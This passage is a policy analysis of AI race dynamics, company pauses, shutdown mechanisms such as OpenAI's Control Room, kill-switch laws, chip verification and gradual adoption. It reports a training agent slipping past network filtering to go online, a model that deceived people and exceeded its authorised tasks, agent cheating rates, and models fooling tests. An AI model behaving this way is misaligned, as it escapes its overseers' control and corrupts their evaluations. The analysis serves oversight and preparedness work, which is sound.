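The firms in the model count only their own lost profits, so a danger too small to restrain them could still be far too large for the public. Greater danger also seems to restrain real people less reliably than it restrains these firms. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) put people in a two-player race in which unsafe choices brought faster progress. Their unsafe choices varied with their position in the race, but not with the level of risk or their own attitude to risk. However, the risk in that experiment fell on the player who took it, whereas an AI catastrophe would also hit rivals.

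Secrecy makes pacing harder. Suppose rivals see a new model only when its developer releases it, six months after building it, and *g* is 0.5. A firm that secretly returns to full speed gains the equivalent of three months of full-speed development before anyone can react. In the middle case, pacing is possible only if the delay before rivals see a new model is short enough. Fudenberg and Koh suggest that embedded evaluators, such as those Amodei proposes, could shorten this delay by reporting on unreleased models.

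This seems to contradict the earlier finding that information adds to the danger. In the 2013 model, a team that learns its rival is close can respond only by taking more risk. In the newer one, firms can promise to race if the other side does, which deters cheating only if they can detect it soon enough. Frontier companies make decisions every week, so the newer model fits their situation better. But a company that discovers it is falling behind might still be tempted to cut its precautions, as the people in the experiment were.

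### How much one company's restraint achieves

Restraint is harder to sustain with more than two companies. Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn (2026), in *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, study firms that divide scarce resources between speed and safety. Splitting the same total resources among more firms shifts resources from safety to speed, which raises the risk. Above a critical market size, firms keep racing even though they expect AGI to do them more harm than good.

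A firm can rationally stay in a race it wishes nobody were running, because leaving does not protect it from a catastrophe caused by the others. Suppose five firms each have an equal chance at a prize worth 50, but there is a 10% chance of a catastrophe that costs every firm 200. A firm that stays in expects to gain 0.9 × 10 = 9 from the prize and lose 20 from catastrophe, a net loss of 11. If it leaves and the risk falls only to 9%, it expects to lose 18, so it does better by staying.

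UChicago News' *Competition may push AI firms to favor speed over safety* notes that competitive pressure could explain why AI executives ask for regulation while spending billions on development, since common rules would relieve that pressure on all firms. In the same model, if a company acting alone can convincingly commit to caution, its rivals should slow down too. More resources can even improve safety when there are few firms, because each can put more into both safety and speed.

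Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, estimates how far rivals would follow. In the paper's model, three companies each choose how much of their compute to spend on capability research. They share the risk of catastrophe, and arriving earlier improves a company's chance of winning a commercial prize.

In the main result, a further month of delay is worthwhile for three companies bound by one rule when it lowers the total hazard by 0.25 percentage points, which matches the rate at which they discount future profits. A company deciding alone counts only a third of the hazard it creates, so it requires a reduction of 0.75 points. The fear of losing the prize adds another 7.5, so the company will wait a month only if that removes about 8.3 points of hazard, 33 times as much as under the common rule.

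| Situation | Compute spent on capability research | Length of the dangerous period | Chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three companies race | 50% | 18 months | 75% |
| One company nearly stops its capability research | 0.06% for that company, 35% for the others | About 20 months for the others | 57% |
| One rule binds all three, with at most a year's delay | 7.7% | 30 months | 47% |
| One rule binds all three, with no deadline | 0.06% | 69 months | 6% |
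| Two companies race | 11% | 28 months | 53% |
| Four or five companies race | 95% | 15 months | 81% |

One company's restraint therefore achieves 27% of what the rule would. Its rivals slow down, as Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues would expect, but only partly. If the restraint is small, they might even speed up. With three companies, that happens if the prize is worth less than three times what each company expects to be worth without it.

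Requiring more safety work has a similar limit. When every company devotes 25% of its compute to safety instead of 5%, the racing companies raise their capability research from 50% to 75%, and the risk falls only to 54%. Gan therefore expects the White House Accord, which audits safety but does not limit speed, not to slow the race.

These figures cannot prove that competition makes companies hurry. The 18 months and the 75% are the AI Futures Project's guesses, and Gan set the strength of competition so that racing companies would spend 50% of their compute on capability research. If the risk at full speed is 25%, the common rule still cuts it to about 4%, but competition then explains less than half of the difference on average.

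In the model, a short delay also lowers a company's chance of winning only slightly. A year's head start multiplies a company's odds against a rival by about 2.5. Three evenly matched companies would each have a 33.3% chance of the prize. If one of them arrived six weeks late, about as long as Anthropic has postponed its next training run, its chance would fall to about 31%. A year's delay would lower it to 17%. A company that refuses to wait even a few weeks must believe the race is much closer to winner-take-all than the model assumes.

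### Whether a country should race anyway

Countries face the same problem, with no government above them to impose a rule. *Against racing to AGI* (Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, 2025) reconstructs the case for racing from four assumptions: AGI is feasible soon, it would let whoever controls it dominate everyone else, a country's security depends on who controls it, and rivals are racing or probably will. A country that accepts all four assumptions is in a prisoner's dilemma. In the paper's illustrative payoffs, each country gets 3 if both hold back and 2 if both race. If only one races, it gets 4 and the other gets 0. Each country does better by racing whatever the other does, so both race and end up worse off than if both had held back.

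The two philosophers dispute the payoffs. Racing makes it more likely that the winner loses control of its own AI, and a rival that expects to be dominated has a reason to start a war first. They also doubt that AGI would bring complete domination. Suppose these dangers reduce the value of racing alone from 4 to 2.5, and of mutual racing from 2 to 1. A country should now hold back if it expects its rival to do the same. With *q* as the chance of that, restraint is better when

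3*q* > 2.5*q* + (1 − *q*),

which is true if *q* is more than two-thirds. The country's best choice now depends on trust, and it can influence its rival through agreements or threats. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum conclude that racing makes sense against an opponent that is certain to race, but think such certainty implausible.

Someone who fears Chinese domination more than they do can answer that being left behind has a value far below 0. If it is −5, the country needs to be more than 92% confident that its rival will hold back before doing so itself. Their argument shows that a dangerous technology does not automatically force rivals to race. It is less persuasive to people who think losing would be nearly as bad as extinction, which corresponds to an enmity close to 1 in the 2013 model.

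### How long the lead is

A country has little room to trust its rivals if they could overtake it in a month. The AI Futures Project estimates that the United States leads China by four to eight months. Other estimates compare the best closed models, which customers can use only through the developer, with open-weight models, which anyone can download. Many of the leading open-weight models are Chinese, so these comparisons provide a rough check on the size of the American lead.

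Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, counts the days open models take to reach scores that closed models had already reached. The research group Epoch AI uses an index that combines many tests, and its *Open-weight models* tracks hacking skill separately. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, from the UK's AI Security Institute, also covers hacking. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) measures the length of task a model can complete, and *How far behind are open models?* combines 17 tests.

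| Source | What it compares | Gap |
|---|---|---|
| Raschka | Kimi K3.1 Pro, from China's Moonshot, on 3 December 2026 | 93 days |
| Raschka | Amazon Ergo, an American model, on the same day | 177 days |
| Epoch AI | General ability, average since January 2026 | 4 months |
| Mozilla | Length of tasks completed | About 4.4 months |
| AISI | Hacking, two recent Chinese models | 4–7 months |
| Epoch AI | Hacking, October 2026 | 6–7 months |
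| *How far behind are open models?* | Tests whose questions are public | 4–6 months |
| *How far behind are open models?* | Tests whose questions are private | 8–10 months |

The disagreement is partly about which skill matters. Open models trail closed ones by more in hacking than in general ability, though AISI found that the hacking gap was narrower than the 6 to 10 months it had measured through most of 2025. Open models also do better on public tests, perhaps because developers can train for those tests. The larger estimates of the gap are therefore probably a better guide to how open models perform on unfamiliar work.

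The American lead also looks smaller when measured just after a Chinese release than just after an American one. Willison (2026), in *Introducing Kimi K3.1 Pro*, reported on 23 October that the model scored 55 on an index run by the testing company Artificial Analysis, second only to Claude Opus 5.5, which scored 58. Six weeks later, after new closed models had come out, Raschka put Kimi three months behind.

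None of these comparisons includes unreleased models that companies use internally, so the true lead could be longer. They also measure past gaps, so they do not show how long a follower would need to catch up if the leader stopped. The AI Futures Project estimates that China would need about a year.

A country with a lead of a few months could require a 60- or 90-day wait once, but it could not repeat the wait after every new model unless its rivals slowed down too. Companies have less room to wait because, by Amodei's account, even less time separates the leading American ones.

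Losing the lead can also undo some of the benefit of caution. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t* describes an evaluation of GLM-5.2, an open model from the Chinese company Z.ai that was a few months behind the best closed models. The model refused none of the testers' hacking or hazardous biology tasks. If a careful company spends four months on safeguards against misuse, criminals may by then have a comparable model without safeguards. The delay still gives defenders time to prepare, and it may slow the open model's developer if that developer was learning from the closed model.

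### What happened when OpenAI slowed down

OpenAI slowed down several times after the Hugging Face attack. On 18 August it announced a two-week pause in some of its reinforcement learning, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules* (2026). OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) describes a second pause, from 20 September to 1 October, in the training and evaluation of the company's most capable models, after a research model gained limited access to the internet.

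OpenAI also shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October, according to Reuters' *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (2026). Saachi Jain, OpenAI's safety chief, said the model fell short of the company's standards in alignment tests. The Wall Street Journal reported that the model deceived people more and had trouble staying within its authorised tasks.

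In November OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra instead. Epoch AI's *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (2026) found that it roughly tied with Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 for first place on Epoch's general index. Astra also did best in the *Frontier Hazard Tracker* (2026), in which the security company Gray Swan measures how often AI agents cheat across 25 scenarios.

| Developer | Model | Runs in which it cheated |
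|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | GPT-6.2 Astra | 0.8% |
| Anthropic | Claude Fable 5.2 | 4.1% |
| Google | Gemini 4 Neon | 8.0% |
| xAI | Grok 4.7 | 50.9% |
| Google | Gemini 3.8 Flash | 62.8% |

A company can therefore pause twice, cancel a release and still have one of the two most capable models on Epoch's index weeks later. That counts against the claim that any restraint is ruinous. The two models tie on the index, but when Epoch's staff graded models by hand on tasks from their own work, GPT-6.2 Astra averaged 65%, 17 points below Claude Fable 5.2.

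The pauses were probably too short to have a visible effect, though nobody knows how well OpenAI would have done without them. Together they lasted about 25 days, and the first covered only part of OpenAI's training. Epoch equates eight points on its index with about four months of progress, so even a complete stop of 25 days would set OpenAI back by less than two points. The cancelled release may have set it back more, since OpenAI went without a new top model for several weeks. OpenAI says its stricter requirements are slowing releases.

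OpenAI's main rival, Anthropic, was not going at full speed either. It announced its own delays in November, and the industry had spent September discussing a slowdown. OpenAI's experience is therefore weak evidence about what would happen to a company that paused for six months while everyone else continued without slowing down.

It is also unclear how much the pauses contributed to the low cheating rate. OpenAI tightened its security, monitoring and release standards in the same months, and any of these changes, or a different training method, could explain it. The two models at the top of Epoch's index also cheated least, so Gray Swan's tests may partly reward general capability, as many older safety tests did. The gap between Google's two models shows how much the rate can vary within one company. And 0.8% is still a lot for agents that work in large numbers. At that rate, July's 1,200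 message-board users would have produced about ten cheats.

### When competition weakened safeguards

Other cases fit the race models better. In April 2025 the Financial Times reported, in *OpenAI slashes AI model safety testing time*, that OpenAI was giving staff and outside testers days to evaluate new models, down from months. People familiar with the testing blamed competitive pressure. OpenAI replied that it had made its evaluations more efficient, partly by automating them, so less time did not necessarily mean less testing. But some dangerous behaviour takes a person weeks to find, and automation does little for tests that nobody has devised.

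The same month, OpenAI revised its safety policy, the Preparedness Framework. The company wrote that "we may adjust our requirements" if a rival released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. It promised to announce any such change and to keep its safeguards stronger than the rival's.

Anthropic made a similar change in February 2026. TIME's *Anthropic Drops Flagship Safety Pledge* reported that the company had withdrawn its promise not to train more capable models unless it could show in advance that its safeguards were adequate. Jared Kaplan, its chief science officer, said that commitments by one company made little sense while competitors kept advancing. Under the new policy, Anthropic would consider a delay if it was leading the race and thought the risk of catastrophe was significant.

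A promise that depends on what rivals do can be a reasonable way to prevent a race. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, firms can keep to a slower pace because each will race if the other does. But this works only once the firms have slowed down and can see each other's progress. In early 2026 neither was true, so the new conditions mostly allowed each company to follow its least careful rival.

Broken promises of compute can be harder to notice, because outsiders cannot see how a company divides its chips. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum cite a 2024 report that OpenAI never delivered the 20% of compute it had promised to its team working on the control of superintelligence. OpenAI disbanded the team that year.

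OpenAI and Anthropic both relaxed their written policies because of what rivals might do, and both later accepted delays. OpenAI's delays followed security failures that it could no longer treat as hypothetical, and Amodei named the July attack as one of his reasons for wanting a slower pace. This suggests that companies will accept some competitive disadvantage once they have seen a danger for themselves, but if the first clear sign of danger is a catastrophe, they would slow down too late to prevent it.

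## Whether development can be halted when needed

A company that waits for clear signs of danger must be able to stop quickly once it sees them. OpenAI had trouble doing so on 20 September 2026. Stan (2026) reports in *OpenAI took 2.5 hours to stop an AI agent that got online* that an agent in a training sandbox found a gap in the network filtering and used it to send questions to an outside chatbot. An alert went off about 12 minutes after the first successful query, and a staff member acknowledged it three minutes later. OpenAI expected the training run to stop automatically, but it continued until staff ended it by hand about two and a half hours after the alert.

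Stabilisation readiness is the standing ability to halt or restrict development. Among other things, someone needs the authority to stop the work and a clear trigger for using it. The stop has to take effect before the damage is done, and rivals need some way to confirm it, or they will have little reason to stop too.

### Inside a company

A month before the September incident, OpenAI set a time limit for responding to serious alerts. According to OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), its monitoring software pages the safety, security and research teams when it detects a likely breach of a critical security boundary. If the teams cannot establish within 30 minutes that the alarm is false, OpenAI expects them to pause the activity. If the September alert was of this kind, the teams exceeded the limit by two hours.

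In November OpenAI announced Control Room, a central system for stopping research jobs. The Chinese news site 凤凰网, in *OpenAI部署“Control Room”控制系统* (2026), describes how it works:

1. Monitoring models read the reasoning and actions of the model in training.
2. If they find a possible problem, they raise an alert or pause the job, depending on the risk.
3. To stop a job, the monitoring system sends its identification number to Control Room.
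4. The next time the job asks the model for output, the software running the model checks whether the job still has permission and refuses the request.

This takes up to 35 seconds, because the software stores permissions for a short time and may act on an old one. If Control Room breaks down, or someone switches it off or tampers with it, the software "fails closed", meaning it refuses every request until Control Room is working again. The system covers all of OpenAI's frontier research jobs, but the company's services for customers have separate shutdown procedures.

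The 35 seconds matter less than the time people take to notice a problem and decide what to do. In September, the agent was active for about two hours and 42 minutes after its first successful query. If staff had used their full half hour and Control Room had then stopped the run, the agent would have been active for 43 minutes. An automatic stop at the first alert would have cut this to under 13 minutes. 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026) reports that OpenAI now trains models without internet access and automatically stops a job if monitoring detects contact with the internet. But in July, OpenAI discovered the attack on Hugging Face only after it was over, so no switch would have helped.

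The system described in OpenAI's *Control Room* may also be the wrong tool for a general halt. It connects research jobs in which a model produces output, which reinforcement learning depends on because the model has to attempt tasks. Pretraining, however, mostly adjusts a model's weights to fit existing text, so a company ordered to stop all frontier training would probably need another way to stop pretraining.

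Reviews between stages of development are slower but do not depend on anyone noticing an emergency. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* divides a model's life into research, use by staff and public release, with a review before each move. A reviewer can hold a model back by withholding approval. However, the first review comes after much of the training, and OpenAI's own people decide whether the model passes.

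OpenAI also wrote the report that disclosed the September incident to the public five days later. Embedded evaluators could have told outsiders sooner, and during a halt they could check the company's records to confirm that jobs had stopped. They would have no power to stop a job themselves unless a law or contract gave it to them.

### What governments can order

American officials have few clear powers to stop frontier training. Representatives Ted Lieu, a Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican, introduced the AI Kill Switch Act in July 2026 to change that. The bill would require developers of the most powerful systems to maintain the technical ability to "throttle, suspend, or shut them down", according to Lieu's *Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch for AI* (2026). The Department of Homeland Security could order a company to use that ability in certain emergencies,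 according to Roll Call's *AI companies would need ‘kill switch’ under new bipartisan bill* (2026). Senator John Kennedy's rival bill would leave control of the switch with the companies.

California's frontier AI law, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, relies on published safety policies, incident reports and fines, and does not set up a procedure for officials to halt training. The EU's AI Act is stronger because the European Commission can require developers to restrict, withdraw or recall a general-purpose model, and can fine developers that refuse.

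| Measure | Status | Who decides | What it reaches |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Kill Switch Act | Introduced in the House, July 2026 | Secretary of Homeland Security | Dangerous systems, which the secretary could have slowed or shut down |
| AI Emergency Button Act | Senator Rand Paul blocked it in September 2026 | The company | The company's own systems |
| California executive order | Governor Gavin Newsom signed it on 18 September 2026 | Still to be settled | Frontier models, once officials have developed a switch |
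| California's frontier AI law | In force | The company | No direct power to halt; officials can seek fines |
| EU AI Act | In force | European Commission | A model's availability in the EU |

These laws mostly concern models that people outside the company can use. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, which it wrote to comply with the Californian and European laws, covers models the company has released but only some risks from models it uses internally. A power to recall a product from the European market would not have stopped the July attack, which came from an internal test in the United States.

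Frazier (2026) objects in *Who, If Anyone, Should Have a License to Kill AI?* that lawmakers have left it dangerously unclear who would use a shutdown switch, what it would shut off and when its use would be justified. Stopping one training run is much easier than shutting down a model that millions of customers use. Stan cites a Bloomberg report that large models are built so that no single failure can stop them, and that they run across data centres in many countries, some of which the developer may not control. Once people have downloaded an open-weight model, nobody can switch off every copy.

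### Whether the United States could act now

The AI Futures Project claims that the US government could make companies slow frontier development "with essentially no further preparation". The claim is most plausible for the group's simplest option, a pause in which all compute goes to outside customers. Only a few companies would have to comply, and they already know what their chips are doing. The group says that with harsh enough penalties, protecting and interviewing whistleblowers might be sufficient to check compliance, though it would prefer auditors inside each company.

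The legal basis for a halt needs more preparation. The group concedes that some of its proposals may need approval from Congress, including an agency that could compel companies to accept audits. It mentions the Defense Production Act as one way to control the supply of compute, but nobody has tested whether that law could stop a training run. A company ordered to stop one could ask a court to block the order while the case was heard.

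The government could also ask companies to pause. It asked Anthropic not to widen access to Mythos, and did so without passing a law. The companies whose leaders wanted a slower pace in September might agree to a pause, though Meta might not. The US could probably arrange a voluntary pause by some companies within days, but a compulsory pause for all of them would take a new law or a court fight.

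The group's own advice supports this more cautious view. It wants the government to choose auditors in advance, agree on what they may see, and test each form of pacing on a small scale. It also warns against waiting for a clear milestone, because companies may pass more dangerous milestones while officials are still arguing about whether AI has reached the first. A footnote considers how to decide when an AI takeover has become irreversible. Two of the early signs it lists are that a chief executive can no longer turn off the company's data centre and that the US government can no longer shut down frontier AI companies, so by either definition, losing the ability to halt development would itself be the catastrophe.

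### An off switch for the world

*AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*, MIRI's 2025 research agenda, uses "Off Switch" for the technical, legal and institutional infrastructure that would let countries jointly halt frontier AI. It is separate from the Halt, the global moratorium that MIRI hopes will follow. MIRI argues that even people who see no need for a moratorium should want countries to be able to impose one, because the same infrastructure would help against terrorism and political instability.

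The off switch would require governments to monitor frontier development, evaluate what they found and enforce restrictions. The agenda lists about 400 research questions, many of them on how to do this, including which chips governments would still have to watch after a halt began, how to make sure that known chips were not being used to break it, and how companies and states should respond to an emergency. The switch is still mostly at the research stage, with no agreed trigger and nobody authorised to use it.

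### Counting and inspecting chips

Most plans for halting AI development rely on controlling compute because it is easier to find than people or ideas. Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, points out that many steps in making advanced AI chips depend on one to three companies. By comparison, each item that nuclear suppliers control has 6 to 59 manufacturers. Frontier training also needs huge buildings and a lot of electricity. Belfield estimated that the largest run possible by 2030 might use 5 gigawatts, as much as a city of a million people.

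Belfield would start with a chip registry in which sellers record each change of ownership. Auditors would randomly check chips' locations against the registry, and inspectors could check the chips for tampering. Companies would notify the government before a frontier training run and might eventually need approval to begin. Since such runs take months and each company does only one or two a year, officials could refuse a run before it started instead of trying to stop it within seconds.

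Auditors could check chips from a distance by sending each one a puzzle that an idle chip can answer quickly. A late answer suggests that the chip is busy with something its operator has not declared. Suppose that during a halt an operator declares 100,000 chips idle but secretly uses 1,000 of them. If auditors test 300 chips at random and the puzzle always works, their chance of finding at least one busy chip is

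1 − 0.99^300 ≈ 95%.

If the operator used only 100 chips, auditors would need to test about 3,000 for the same chance. Both numbers are manageable. The puzzle does not reveal what the chip is computing.

Under Belfield's proposed Secure Chips Agreement, only countries that complied with international safeguards could import the most advanced chips. This could give a country that needed foreign chips a strong reason to comply, but the threat would be weaker against a country that could make its own. Belfield also expects these institutions to take years or decades to build, which would be too slow if AI automates programming by 2030, as the AI Futures Project expects.

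### What verification cannot yet do

The random test works only on chips that auditors know about, so it will not find a data centre that never joined the registry. IFP proposes that US intelligence agencies look for such sites without the other country's cooperation, and the AI Futures Project wants governments to act early to keep the amount of hidden compute small.

The puzzle also cannot distinguish permitted work from forbidden work. A chip serving customers and a chip generating attempts for reinforcement learning are both busy, and they look much the same from outside because in both cases a model is producing text. An embedded auditor could tell them apart by reading the company's records, but a rival state is unlikely to give foreign auditors that access.

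Software can help check whether companies are complying with a halt. A chip's secure hardware can certify which program the chip is running, and cryptographic proofs can confirm a result without revealing the data behind it. The AI Futures Project thinks a company would find these methods hard to defeat without physically altering its own machines. A state could alter the machines, or tamper with chips before installation. Checking a state's compliance would therefore require special hardware, such as devices that record traffic between chips, or changes to data centres that let them run models but not train them.

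IFP wants the government and industry to build one fully verifiable data centre to test verification methods. If these methods work, an international halt could stop training while leaving existing services running. The AI Futures Project expects that without preparation, each country might have to shut down most of its AI chips, including those that serve hospitals and banks.

Compute limits would also have to tighten over time. Governments have used 10^26 operations as a threshold for extra scrutiny of a training run, and Belfield explains that they mean to raise it as AI advances so that it covers only the largest runs. A halt needs the reverse. If better algorithms halve the compute needed for a given ability every eight months, the rate Carlsmith cites, then after two years a developer could match a 10^26 run with

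10^26 / 2^3 = 1.25 × 10^25 operations.

That is less than Belfield's figure for GPT-4, which OpenAI released in 2023. Even if a halt slowed this improvement, inspectors would have to watch more data centres, including smaller ones, each year. Belfield acknowledges that the approach would be much less attractive if algorithms improved significantly or developers learned to spread training across many sites.

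### The US-China talks

A worldwide halt would require both the United States and China, which began to discuss AI risk at the highest level in 2026. After a summit in September, the US government announced a regular dialogue on AI and a channel for reporting AI incidents (Axios, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, 2026). President Trump and President Xi Jinping discussed AI again in Shenzhen in November.

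Accounts of the Shenzhen talks differ in how much each side put on record. According to Thorbecke's *The AI arms race has a new front* (2026), China's account said that the two countries should keep AI "always under human control". Trump said they had agreed on the need for "joint guardrails" but gave no details. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent described a more specific agreement, that people must always be involved in military decisions made with AI. Voice of America's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* (2026) noted that no written statement released after the talks included this agreement.

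None of these reported commitments provides for inspections, a limit on training or a joint decision to halt. The incident channel could still be useful. If AI agents from an American company broke into Chinese computers, American officials could use it to explain that nobody had ordered the attack, and China would be less likely to retaliate. But the officials would first have to know about the attack, so the channel depends on companies monitoring their agents well and reporting what they find.

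IFP recommended in August that the US government use its dialogue with China to write joint guidelines on rapid gains in AI capability and to prepare ways of verifying an agreement. Engineers from both countries could test verification devices on a sample data centre without either government promising to slow down. This would be a modest step, but it would start the slowest part of the work before an emergency.

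### What readiness costs and how it can fail

An emergency switch slows development very little while it is unused, but detecting emergencies takes additional compute. OpenAI estimates that monitoring adds about 20% to the compute used by the jobs it covers. If those jobs used a quarter of a company's compute, the company would need 5% more in total. That is a delay of just under two weeks if its compute doubles every six months, which is a small delay to accept for keeping the option to stop.

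False alarms are a bigger problem for a government than for a company. Suppose monitors check 100,000 jobs a month, ten of which are dangerous. They catch nine of the ten and wrongly flag 0.1% of the harmless jobs, or about 100, so only about 8% of the alarms are real. A company can pause a job at every alarm, because a false alarm interrupts only that job. A government halt would stop the whole industry, so the government needs stronger evidence before it acts and will respond more slowly.

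Failing closed also has a drawback, because a hacker who could not take control of OpenAI's models might still stop its research by breaking Control Room. Such a shutdown is tolerable for an experiment but dangerous for software that helps run a hospital, so a national switch should treat the two differently.

Officials could also use a switch against companies they disliked. A uniform limit on compute would be harder to abuse this way, and the AI Futures Project adds that auditors could more easily prove that an official had taken a bribe to ignore a violation of the limit.

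Developers could also use the existence of a switch as an excuse to go faster. Suppose a halt would prevent catastrophe in 60% of emergencies. If developers trusted it so much that they took risks that tripled the number of emergencies, there would be 20% more catastrophes than without the switch (3 × 0.4 = 1.2). Nobody knows the real success rate, so a government should not treat an untested switch as a reason to relax other safeguards.

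### What a realistic drill would test

Newsom's order directs California officials to check regularly that the state's switch works, so California could be one of the first governments to hold a drill. At an AI company, the organisers could secretly start a harmless job that contacts a decoy server outside the sandbox. They would record when the monitors noticed it, when staff responded and when the last chip running the job stopped. They should hold some drills at night and some with Control Room unavailable, and include an expensive training run that managers would be reluctant to interrupt. Evaluators would compare the company's account with independent records and look for jobs the system had missed.

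A national drill for halting AI development would begin with an ambiguous report and a deadline. Officials would have to decide which law applied, who could sign the order and which services to exempt. They would then send the order to several companies at once, including one that had agreed in advance to refuse. Lawyers could argue the refusal before a retired judge while inspectors tried to confirm that the other companies had switched their chips from training models to serving customers. The organisers would also measure how long it took to restart work after a false alarm, because officials who expect a halt to last months may wait too long to order one.

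For the international part, American and Chinese officials could use the incident channel to report an invented accident. Each country could then let the other inspect one of its data centres. Publishing how long the reporting and inspections took would show both countries where to improve.

Even a successful drill would leave some doubt, because it could not reveal undeclared data centres. A model as ready to fool a test as July's agents were might also recognise the drill and cooperate. A drill should therefore have other AI systems try to keep a job running after the order to stop, on isolated computers where a failure would do no harm.

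## How fast society can absorb the change

An orderly transition would depend on how quickly workers can find new jobs, legislators can write rules and engineers can repair software, even if no AI system escaped control and nobody had to order a halt.

In *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, MacAskill and Moorhouse (2025) of the research group Forethought argue that AI could compress a century of technological progress into a decade. People would still think, learn and negotiate at roughly their present speed, so they would have less time to respond to each development. MacAskill and Moorhouse compare this to living through the inventions of the last hundred years while awake for an hour and forty minutes a day.

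The Cuban Missile Crisis would have lasted 31 hours if it had unfolded ten times as fast. Robert F. Kennedy, who took part in the negotiations, later wrote that a decision within 24 hours would probably have been quite different and "filled with far more risks". Other delays come from procedure, which a government can shorten much more easily than it can make people think faster. For example, the FDA has to announce its advisory meetings at least 15 days ahead, which may be why it discussed Pfizer's COVID vaccine almost a month after the trial results came out.

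### Workers who cannot leave quickly

Lehr and Restrepo model the economy as a set of islands, each representing a kind of job. When machines can do an island's work, the wage there falls to what the machine costs. Workers leave slowly, as they find other jobs or learn new skills. In the long run everyone earns more, but workers still on the island lose income and have no insurance against the change.

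A temporary tax on machines can help the workers who compete with them. Suppose a machine can do a task for $80 that used to pay a worker $100. Without a tax, the worker's pay falls to $80. A 10% tax raises the cost of using the machine to $88, so pay falls only to $88, and the government collects $8 each time the machine does the task. Lehr and Restrepo (2024), in *Optimal Gradualism*, estimated the best tax for two past disruptions in the United States.

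| | Automation of routine jobs | Competition from Chinese imports |
|---|---|---|
| Share of affected workers who move to other work each year | 2.7% | 1.8% |
| Their loss of welfare without a tax | 1–3% | 9.5–12% |
| Best tax at first | 7.5–10%, from 1985 to 1995 | 5–10%, from 1991 to 2000 |
| Their welfare with the tax | No loss, and a gain of up to 1% | A loss of less than 9% |

If 2.7% of workers in disrupted jobs leave them each year, about three-quarters will still be there after ten years, not counting retirements. The tax should shrink as workers leave, and sooner if it discourages them from leaving.

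These results support slowing the use of machines but not their invention. If weaker research had left the machine costing $88, the worker would also earn $88, but the extra $8 would be spent building the machine, leaving nothing to share out. Lehr and Restrepo found no overall gain from slower technological progress in either case, even without a tax. Their argument therefore supports taxing automation better than pacing frontier development.

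The case for the tax depends on the government being unable to tell who lost work to machines. If it could pay those people directly, it would have no reason to make machines more expensive. In practice such payments have been tiny. Lehr and Restrepo cite an estimate that a US programme for workers displaced by trade paid out less than one extra cent for each dollar of income they lost.

Their model also assumes that workers can move to other occupations. The routine occupations they studied employed 37.5% of American workers in 1985, and the rest of the economy could take in the people who left. If AI learned most kinds of work within a few years, the losses could be much larger than 1–3%.

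### Waiting to learn about harms

A different reason for gradual adoption, from Acemoglu and Lensman, is that nobody yet knows how harmful a new technology will be. In their model, each sector of the economy chooses when to switch to the technology. A disaster may later reveal that it has many harmful uses, and some sectors will then be unable to switch back. Each year without a disaster is weak evidence that the technology is less harmful, so adoption should start slowly and speed up.

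In their numerical example, the initial chance of a disaster is 20%, and a disaster that is coming takes 20 years to arrive on average. If μ is the chance that one is still to come after *t* years without one, then

μ/(1 − μ) = 0.25 × e^(−0.05*t*).

*Regulating Transformative Technologies* (Acemoglu and Lensman, 2024) models how quickly society should adopt a new technology that might cause a disaster. In the model, the chance that it will do so falls to about 8% after 20 years without a disaster and 3% after 40. Output grows by 2% a year with the old technology. If the new one raises growth to 2.6%, the optimal time to full adoption is about 40 years, and if it raises growth to 3.8%, almost 60.

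In the model, a more capable technology should spread more slowly because it also does more damage after a disaster, and that damage grows as fast as the technology improves. By the model's formula, about three-quarters of sectors should have switched after 40 years in the slower-growth case and only 30% in the faster one.

The example understates the loss from waiting because it assumes the new technology starts out no better than the old one. Under the formula, even the safest sector would wait about 18 years in the slower-growth case. Many people already find AI useful, so waiting would deprive them of some benefit from the first day. If no disaster came, an economy that had switched fully at the start would be 13% richer after 20 years than one that had not switched, or 43% richer in the faster-growth case.

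The result also assumes that society learns about harms at the same rate whether or not anyone uses the technology. The economist Joshua Gans (not the Gan whose pacing models appear above) questions this in *How Learning About Harms Impacts the Optimal Rate of Artificial Intelligence Adoption* (2025). He finds that if regulators learn from actual use, faster adoption is generally better because it reveals problems sooner. The case for faster adoption is stronger still if people can stop using the technology when they find a problem.

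Both arguments can be right about different uses of AI. A school can drop a tutoring program at the end of term, but nobody can recall a dangerous open-weight model after thousands of people have downloaded it. As a compromise, Acemoglu and Lensman suggest letting sectors with little potential for harm adopt AI freely while the most dangerous ones wait until a set date. They expect firms to adopt it too quickly otherwise, because firms bear only part of the damage.

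### A speed limit that changes with the evidence

Koh and Sanguanmoo (2026), in *Technology Speed Limits*, allow for learning from both use and waiting. They study an adaptive speed limit, which caps how far a developer may scale up a technology in each period. The regulator raises the cap as reassuring evidence arrives and holds it steady after bad news. They prove that this gives society the best guarantee in the worst case, however the developer learns. The argument runs roughly as follows:

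1. The regulator works out how fast it would scale up the technology itself, using only what it knows, and makes that the limit.
2. The developer knows at least as much as the regulator and is more willing to gamble, because it bears less of the harm or captures more of the gain.
3. If the developer stays below the limit, it must have a reason for caution. A reason strong enough to slow a gambler would also justify caution by society.
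4. If the developer goes right up to the limit, society gets the regulator's own plan.

With the adaptive limit, society therefore does at least as well as if the regulator had run the technology itself. A fixed ceiling lacks this guarantee because it cannot respond to what people learn. Of the policies that offer the guarantee, the adaptive limit is the only one the regulator would never have reason to replace partway through.

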